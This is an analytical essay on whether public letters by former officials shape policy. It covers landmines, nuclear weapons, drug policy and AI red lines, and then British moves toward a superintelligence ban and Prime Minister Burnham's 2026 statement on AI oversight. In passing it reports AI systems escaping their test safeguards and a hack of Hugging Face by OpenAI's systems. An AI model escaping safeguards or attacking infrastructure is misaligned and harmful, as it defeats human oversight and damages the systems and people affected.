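On 3 April 1996 the New York Times printed an open letter to President Bill Clinton from retired American generals and admirals. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs. *Influence and Outcome* (Chester, 1999), a master's thesis by a serving army officer, counts 14 signatories, while The Independent's *Schwartzkopf calls for ban on mines* (1996) counts 15. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, a campaign group, had drafted the letter.

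The retired officers asked Clinton to lead efforts towards a "total and permanent international ban" on anti-personnel landmines. Their proposal excluded anti-tank mines and mines that a soldier sets off by command. They also argued that American forces could do without the weapon, the point on which a retired general's opinion carried the most weight.

Six weeks later Clinton announced his policy, with Jones in the audience. In *Remarks on the Antipersonnel Landmines Initiative* (Clinton, 1996), he promised to seek a worldwide ban "as soon as possible" and ordered the armed forces to stop using mines that stay live until someone clears them or steps on them. The United States was to destroy more than 4 million of these by 1999. But he made an exception for Korea, and until an international ban took effect, he reserved the right to use mines that destroy themselves after a few days.

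Chester considers this essentially no change. That seems too harsh given the 4 million mines, but the generals asked for a total ban and did not get one.

Even the partial result is hard to credit to them, because the government had begun to reconsider its position before they wrote. By mid-March General John Shalikashvili, the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had ordered a review of the military's opposition to a ban and was reportedly inclined to get rid of all such mines. After the letter appeared, he said that he too wanted to end the tragedy, but that he was not paid to look at it only from that side and owed something to the soldiers who might die without mines to protect them. Two weeks later the Pentagon dismissed Timothy Connolly, an official who had publicly compared landmines to chemical weapons. Clinton told campaigners at a dinner that he supported a ban but feared a rupture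 with the military. He was also running for re-election against Bob Dole, who had been wounded in the Second World War.

Some retired generals opposed restrictions on landmines, and they outnumbered the 14 signatories who had taken the other side in 1996. *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (Kozaryn, 1997), from the American military's press service, reports that 24 retired four-star generals wrote to Clinton in July 1997 to oppose two senators' proposal to stop funding new deployments of anti-personnel mines. The serving chiefs had sent the Senate a similar letter eleven days earlier.

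Other governments negotiated a treaty banning mines without waiting for the United States. Time's *No clean sweep for mines* reports that American negotiators asked for an exception allowing the United States to use mines in Korea for another 19 years, and that 89 countries approved the ban without that exception. *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First* (Leklem, 1998) reports that the Clinton administration promised in 1998 to sign by 2006 if it could find suitable alternatives. The United States has never joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary lifted the geographic limits on using mines in December 2025, and that five European states were leaving the treaty that winter because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

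Jones and Schwarzkopf also backed the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *CWC support continues to grow*. The US Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The Clinton administration and the serving chiefs also wanted it, whereas the two retired generals were on the losing side when the Pentagon disagreed with them.

### Four American statesmen and nuclear abolition, from 2007

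In January 2007 George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn called in the Wall Street Journal for a world free of nuclear weapons. Shultz and Kissinger had been Republican secretaries of state, Perry a Democratic defence secretary, and Nunn the Democratic chairman of the Senate's armed services committee. Perry had argued in April 1996, while still in office, that removing the mines in Korea could cost thousands of lives in a war.

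They wanted the United States to revive the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons and take steps towards it, such as deep cuts, longer warning times before a launch, and ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. In the 2008 election both candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, endorsed the goal. Obama repeated it as president in Prague in April 2009 and received the four men at the White House the next month. In 2010 he signed New START, a treaty with Russia that capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. But the Senate never voted again on the test ban treaty, and Obama planned to modernise the arsenal. New START expired in February 2026.

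This is the best case for the influence of former officials. Kissinger had made his name with a book on how to fight a limited nuclear war, so his support made it harder to call the goal naive. McCain's endorsement suggests that the goal had become respectable in both parties.

The treaty is weaker evidence of the four men's influence, because an earlier arms treaty was due to expire in December 2009 and almost any president would have had to negotiate with Moscow. Obama had also written in favour of disarmament as a student in 1983. The four men probably had more effect on what presidents felt able to say about nuclear weapons than on how many weapons they kept.

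### The Global Commission on Drug Policy, from 2011

The Global Commission on Drug Policy published its first report in June 2011. Its members included Shultz and the former presidents of Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. They asked governments to stop treating drug users who do no harm to others as criminals, and to experiment with legal regulation, especially of cannabis. One member, George Papandreou, was the serving prime minister of Greece. His membership shows that a sitting head of government can sign a call of this kind, though he left office five months later, during Greece's debt crisis.

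The American and Mexican governments rejected the report at once. Uruguay later legalised cannabis (in 2013), as did Canada (in 2018), but none of the former presidents who led the commission came from either country. In those presidents' countries, judges did more than governments. Brazil's supreme court decriminalised possession of small amounts of cannabis in 2024. Mexico's supreme court ruled against the ban on recreational use, while the Mexican Congress failed to agree on a law. Colombia's Congress voted down legalisation in 2023.

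Public opinion was also changing before the commission existed. In Gallup's polls, American support for legal cannabis rose from 36% in 2005 to 50% in 2011, and voters in Colorado and Washington state legalised it in 2012.

The commission's influence is easier to see at the United Nations, where the sitting governments of Colombia, Guatemala and Mexico asked in 2012 for an early special session on drugs. Colombia's president, Juan Manuel Santos, had already questioned the war on drugs in public. The session took place in 2016 and left the three drug treaties unchanged. The former presidents may have made it easier for their successors to ask for the debate, but they could not decide its result.

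### The letter for the nuclear ban treaty, 2020

On 21 September 2020, a group of 56 former presidents, prime ministers, foreign ministers and defence ministers wrote a letter asking their countries' leaders to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They came from 20 NATO members, Japan and South Korea, and included Ban Ki-moon, the former head of the United Nations, and two former secretaries-general of NATO. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons organised the letter.

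This campaign most resembles the AI calls of the four. Former leaders asked for a prohibition that their own governments opposed, in countries that mostly had no nuclear weapons but relied on the United States for protection. None of the 22 countries has joined the treaty, and NATO's members jointly repeated their opposition that December. The treaty took effect in January 2021 solely through ratifications by states outside these alliances.

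Several of the governments softened slightly. Norway, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the treaty's first meeting in 2022. New coalitions had taken office in Norway and Germany the year before and had promised to observe, so the elections explain this at least as well as the letter does. Germany and Norway did not attend the third meeting in March 2025, when the war in Ukraine was in its fourth year.

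Surprise doesn't explain much here. A former NATO secretary-general who endorses a treaty that NATO rejects is clearly taking an unexpected position, but serving leaders already had the same intelligence, the same American ally and presumably a fair idea of the arguments, so they probably learned little from the endorsement.

### What the AI calls have changed internationally

The Global Call for AI Red Lines says it has kept up momentum since September 2025. It reports contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and a working group on red lines in a UNESCO network of civil society and academic organisations. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of scientists writes for governments, recognised red lines in 2026 as an emerging idea in governance. These effects are probably real, but they are limited to experts and the language of conferences.

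According to the same page, participants at every workshop "independently" arrived at the same six areas of danger, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The organisers convened the workshops and their own list of examples already covered all six areas, so the agreement is less surprising than they suggest.

They also mention political leaders who support binding guardrails, among them Premier Li Qiang and Pope Francis. The call can't have caused either man's support, because Li proposed his world AI organisation two months before it and Francis had already died in April 2025.

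Some of the UN's work also came too early to be an effect of the call. The General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, a month before the call's launch. The organisers hoped that the dialogue's meeting in Geneva in July 2026 would produce a list of red lines, but the Assembly had designed it to end with a non-binding summary by the chairs. They had also hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, but the summit's declaration relied on voluntary cooperation and prohibited nothing.

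The UN text that most closely matches the call is a resolution the General Assembly adopted in late 2025 on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. The organisers' first example of a red line covers the same subject. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution. Diplomats had been working on the question for years, and Biden and Xi had reached an understanding on it in 2024, so the resolution can be explained without the call. Trump and Xi also discussed guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but nothing connects that conversation to the former presidents who signed the call.

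The call may more plausibly have influenced governments through Finland. In September 2025 the Finnish foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, spoke at a meeting alongside the UN General Assembly where two of the call's lead organisers also appeared. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* quotes her saying that AI must respect human rights and humanitarian law, but does not report that she or any other government speaker backed red lines. A year later her president helped to initiate the September call. Like the organisers' proposals, that call includes thresholds and verification, but AI companies had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds. The leaders cited AI systems that had recently escaped their test safeguards, and such incidents probably did more to prompt the September call than the previous year's signatures.

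By 5 December, there was no public sign of either step the organisers had proposed for meeting the end-of-2026 deadline: a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement launching negotiations. Neither the September call nor the Paris declaration prohibits anything or opens treaty talks. The Assembly's committees do most of their work on resolutions in October and November, so a new text would have to move unusually fast. In the week of the launch, Semafor predicted that the United States and China were unlikely to slow down for red lines, and that prediction has held up.

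### Whether the statements are too vague for policy

Dean Ball, a former official, objected to the Statement on Superintelligence when it appeared in October 2025. He had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan as an adviser in the White House's science and technology office, which he left that summer. In a post on X, he argued that such statements are too vague to turn into policy and that signing them is pleasant but counterproductive. On regulation more broadly, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, that he feared we would "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the world we were trying to avoid.

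The organisers mostly answer that they are setting the agenda, and the organisers of the Red Lines call leave the definitions to later talks. Treaties often start this way. The four statesmen who called for eliminating nuclear weapons in 2007 couldn't say how anyone would verify that the last one had been destroyed, but two presidential candidates still adopted their goal.

The landmine letter shows that a short public appeal can be exact about what it would forbid. Its signatories exempted whole classes of mine in a single sentence. The superintelligence statement was harder to make exact because nobody has built what it would ban, but its drafters could at least have said who should decide when the ban ends.

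Max Tegmark gave another answer when he and Ball debated the ban on a programme hosted by Liron Shapira. According to an unsigned summary, *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, he would not ask regulators to define superintelligence. Developers would have to show that a system will not teach terrorists to make biological weapons, cannot overthrow the government and will not escape human control. His proposal is much closer to something a parliament could pass, but it is also closer to licensing than to the prohibition that people signed. Several serving governments already ask for a weaker version of his proposal when they call for tests before release.

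One remaining practical difficulty is that scientists can hardly agree that superintelligence "will be done safely" without experimenting on systems that come close to it, and a ban on development would stop those experiments. A government that wrote the statement into law would have to license a laboratory to run them, and then decide how to keep that laboratory from being the first to build superintelligence.

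## Britain in 2026: from a letter by former ministers to a prime minister's statement

In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on building superintelligence. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that AI was close to a dangerous tipping point and proposed international rules on oversight. Most of the documents are public, so readers can compare the request with the answer and check the reasons Burnham gave.

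### The campaign before the letter

The campaigners had first lobbied Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former environment minister, led more than 100 parliamentarians in urging him to resist American pressure against strict AI rules, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, an energy minister under Starmer until 2025, wanted more than regulation. In January 2026 he asked in the House of Lords what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argued that Britain had helped to negotiate the treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines and could do the same for AI. He raised the question within about a year of leaving office, so he may already have held this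 view as a minister. But Hansard (2026) shows that he opened the debate by thanking ControlAI for its support, so its campaign may have persuaded him after he left.

The government's answers were cautious. When Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, asked on 3 February when superintelligence would arrive, Lord Leong, a government whip, replied that there was "considerable debate", according to Hansard. He said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and pointed to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

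Burnham took office in the week of 20 July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of the month Berger was leading ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise advanced AI as a security threat, and that over 125 lawmakers supported the campaign.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel was one of them. He had already signed an open letter calling for an international prohibition, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The letter was probably the Statement on Superintelligence. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he cited the summer's hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems and announced a bill for September. He also said AI safety must be part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

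### What Sobel's bill would forbid

On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which ControlAI wrote, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from some months earlier, may differ in detail from the version before parliament, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes the same definition, offences and duty to seek a global ban.

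The draft defines superintelligence by the danger it poses to the state and makes no comparison with human intellect. The definition covers any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

A developer still can't measure that before training starts, so the drafters added three kinds of "precursor" that could be measured earlier. The first is computing power, and its large suppliers would have to record who uses it. The second is a set of four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The third is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones.

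Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Deliberately improving one of the four skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence, so a company that trained a model to break into networks on its own would risk these penalties even if it had no interest in superintelligence. The ban also binds the Crown, so on its face it would stop a British intelligence agency from building the same tool.

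Automated AI research would carry the same penalties unless a person approved its aims and methods before each important stage. A laboratory that lets its systems choose their own experiments would have to change how it works or move the work outside the United Kingdom, where the offences would not apply. This matters most for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

Including precursors in the ban addresses the definition problem better than any of the 2025 calls did, but it also makes the ban much wider. Good cyber defence, for example, draws on much of the same knowledge as attack, and the drafters leave ministers to set precautions that separate the two.

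The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government did not consider the bill the "right approach", though it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. When the former ministers wrote to Burnham three days later, his government had already stated its position.

The bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. There is no sign that MPs debated or voted on it that day. On such Fridays, bills like Sobel's wait behind others that have priority, and once time runs out, a single MP can block one by shouting "object". Pinsent Masons had pointed out in September that private members' bills very rarely become law without government support.

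### Who signed the letter

In the letter, dated 11 September, the signatories asked Burnham to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan reported that they wanted him to assemble "a coalition of the willing". Signatories named in the press included Goldsmith; Robin Butler, head of the civil service from 1988 to 1998; Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland; John McDonnell, a Labour MP who has never been a minister; and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin.

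The first four were already on ControlAI's list of supporters for its milder statement, which asks for binding regulation. In May 2026 that list had about 120 names, about 88 of them from the Westminster parliament and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Nearly as many MPs and peers therefore signed the letter as had signed the milder statement. This is some evidence against the idea, suggested by the small number of Canadian signatures, that legislators are much less willing to sign for a ban than for regulation. The comparison slightly overstates their willingness to sign for a ban, because the campaigners could go back to people they had already persuaded, and the Hugging Face hack had happened in between.

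About twenty people on the May list had been British government ministers. The table shows some of the better-known ones, plus Foster and Butler.

| Name | Former post | Did the post cover AI? | Publicly backed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viscount Camrose | Minister for AI | Yes | Binding regulation |
| Sir John Whittingdale | Culture secretary, later minister for data | Partly | Binding regulation |
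| Lord Browne | Defence secretary | No | Binding regulation |
| Lord Hunt | Health and energy minister | No | Binding regulation and a moratorium |
| Lord Goldsmith | Environment minister | No | Binding regulation and the September letter |
| Baroness Foster | First minister of Northern Ireland | No | Binding regulation and the September letter |
| Lord Butler | Head of the civil service | No | Binding regulation and the September letter |

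Camrose (Jonathan Berry), who was minister for AI under Rishi Sunak, is the most informative of these cases. His support for ControlAI's milder statement does not show that he signed the September letter. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reports that he wanted explicit regulation of systems that pose existential risks, including off-switches, ways to retrain them, and independent oversight. His proposals were closer in substance to Burnham's later ones than to Sobel's bill, except that Camrose wanted them in law. He was the former minister who knew the subject best, and he publicly asked for oversight even though he had left office and was free to ask for anything.

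No serving minister could have signed the September letter without breaking collective responsibility, because the government had just rejected the bill. A current minister might have backed the campaign earlier, as a backbencher. Neither Burnham nor Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who now has a seat in the cabinet, was on ControlAI's list in May. About 25 Labour MPs were on it, and one of them may have become a junior minister in July, but that minister would have endorsed binding regulation, not a ban.

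Labour had itself promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, which Ritchie quotes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

### What changed by the end of November

Burnham had already acknowledged at Prime Minister's Questions in September that AI posed "risks to national security", AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported. He was answering a question about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute.

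On 29 November the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to him. They said AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI, for example, valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. De Zoete and Burnikell believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) also quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only "once it is already under way".

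Burnham published the letter the next day and read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne posted is the best record of his reasons (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham said the prospect of AI building better AI without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One apparent case was an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

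The advice Burnham received was alarming and led him to express more worry in public than his government had in September, but he still did not propose a ban. This is evidence against the idea that confidential advice keeps people in office cautious.

### The letter and the statement compared

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants international agreement. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and is kept out of the hands of bad actors. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails during its G20 presidency.

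The table compares this with what the signatories asked for, either in the letter or by supporting the bill. The details of the bill come from ControlAI's draft.

| Subject | The letter and the bill | Burnham's statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence | A ban on developing, deploying or operating it | "Humans must always retain control over AI systems" |
| AI that improves AI | A crime unless people approve each important stage | A warning of a "dangerous tipping point"; openness and incident reports |
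| Checks on companies | Inspectors with a right to enter premises and test systems | Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies |
| Emergencies | Orders to stop work for up to six months, renewable | None announced for AI developers |
| Penalties | Up to life in prison; fines linked to turnover | None announced for AI developers |
| International aim | A worldwide prohibition | A compact on the four guardrails |
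| Route | The G20 presidency and a coalition of the willing | The G20 presidency |

Only the last row shows much agreement. In the row on company checks, the two sides want similar information, but Burnham is relying on developers to cooperate. He "asked" them to be transparent and offered the Institute's help with independent evaluation. If the Financial Times was right about Anthropic, a company is free to decline that help. The bill's drafters clearly expected such voluntary arrangements, because their text would prevent a developer from defending itself in court by showing that it had followed a code of practice.

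Burnham did commit the government to setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and to making the Institute's expertise available to other countries. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had earlier proposed a "kill switch" amendment to that bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The government's amendment, announced on 30 November, is much more modest and commits it to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover its own services.

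The first guardrail, that AI must do what we want, could still lead to stricter policy than Burnham proposed. Faisal reports that De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If they are right, a strict reading of the guardrail would rule out more powerful models until someone finds such a method. The Statement on Superintelligence sets roughly the same condition for safety. But Burnham presented control as a goal for negotiation, so developers don't have to achieve it before continuing.

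### Whether the letter mattered

Campaigners can point to the timing and the G20 as signs of their influence. In July, Sobel called for AI safety to be part of the G20 presidency, and the signatories repeated the request on 11 September. Burnham said that same month that AI would be at the top of the agenda, and he spent much of a committee hearing on it 80 days after the letter. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, though that doesn't show how much of its advice anyone there accepted.

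The shared G20 route is weaker evidence than it appears that the letter to Burnham influenced his statement, because campaigners and civil servants looking for a place to raise AI would both have thought of the G20 anyway. Britain was already due to chair it in 2027, and AI safety had been a theme of British diplomacy since Sunak's 2023 summit.

Burnham gave other reasons for his intervention. He told the committee that it came from the Institute, conversations with other leaders and the AI companies, some of which had said intervention was needed. "Even they are becoming worried," he said. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office mentions neither the September letter nor Sobel's bill. This omission doesn't prove much, because a prime minister has reasons not to credit people whose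 main request he has refused. But the dates support his account, since his calls with Amodei and Hassabis and the Institute's letter came immediately before the statement.

The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee probably also had some influence. Its chair, Byrne, is himself a former minister, who was chief secretary to the Treasury until 2010. The committee asked in July to meet the Institute, and on 7 September it wrote to de Zoete, still pressing for a date (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). In mid-November it published a report on AI safety, and Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed many of its own. Governments are expected to reply to such reports, but not to open letters.

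Other countries offer a rough comparison. The September call by Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb already contained most of what Burnham proposed ten weeks later, and few of the leaders who joined it are known to have received a letter like the British one. A government can evidently reach this position without 70 legislators demanding a ban, so the letter was probably not necessary for Burnham's statement. The letter may have made the statement easier by showing that politicians from several parties would welcome a stronger line. Only Downing Street papers or his advisers' testimony could show how much this helped.

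Of the former politicians, Sunak has the most easily traced influence on the 2026 statement, and it came from something he did in office three years earlier. Burnham credited him in front of the committee with establishing the AI Security Institute.

### The G20 route

Burnham's plan depends on governments that have so far resisted it. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. By early September the United States had secured a G20 agreement on light-touch AI regulation, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Burnham may have had this in mind when he borrowed the word "guardrails" from Donald Trump and credited him. The signatories' coalition of the willing would avoid an American veto, but it would leave out the country where most frontier developers work.

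The Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The Manchester summit follows in November 2027. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubts that the timetable will hold. Sobel's bill would have taken effect three months after becoming law and applied only to work done in Britain.
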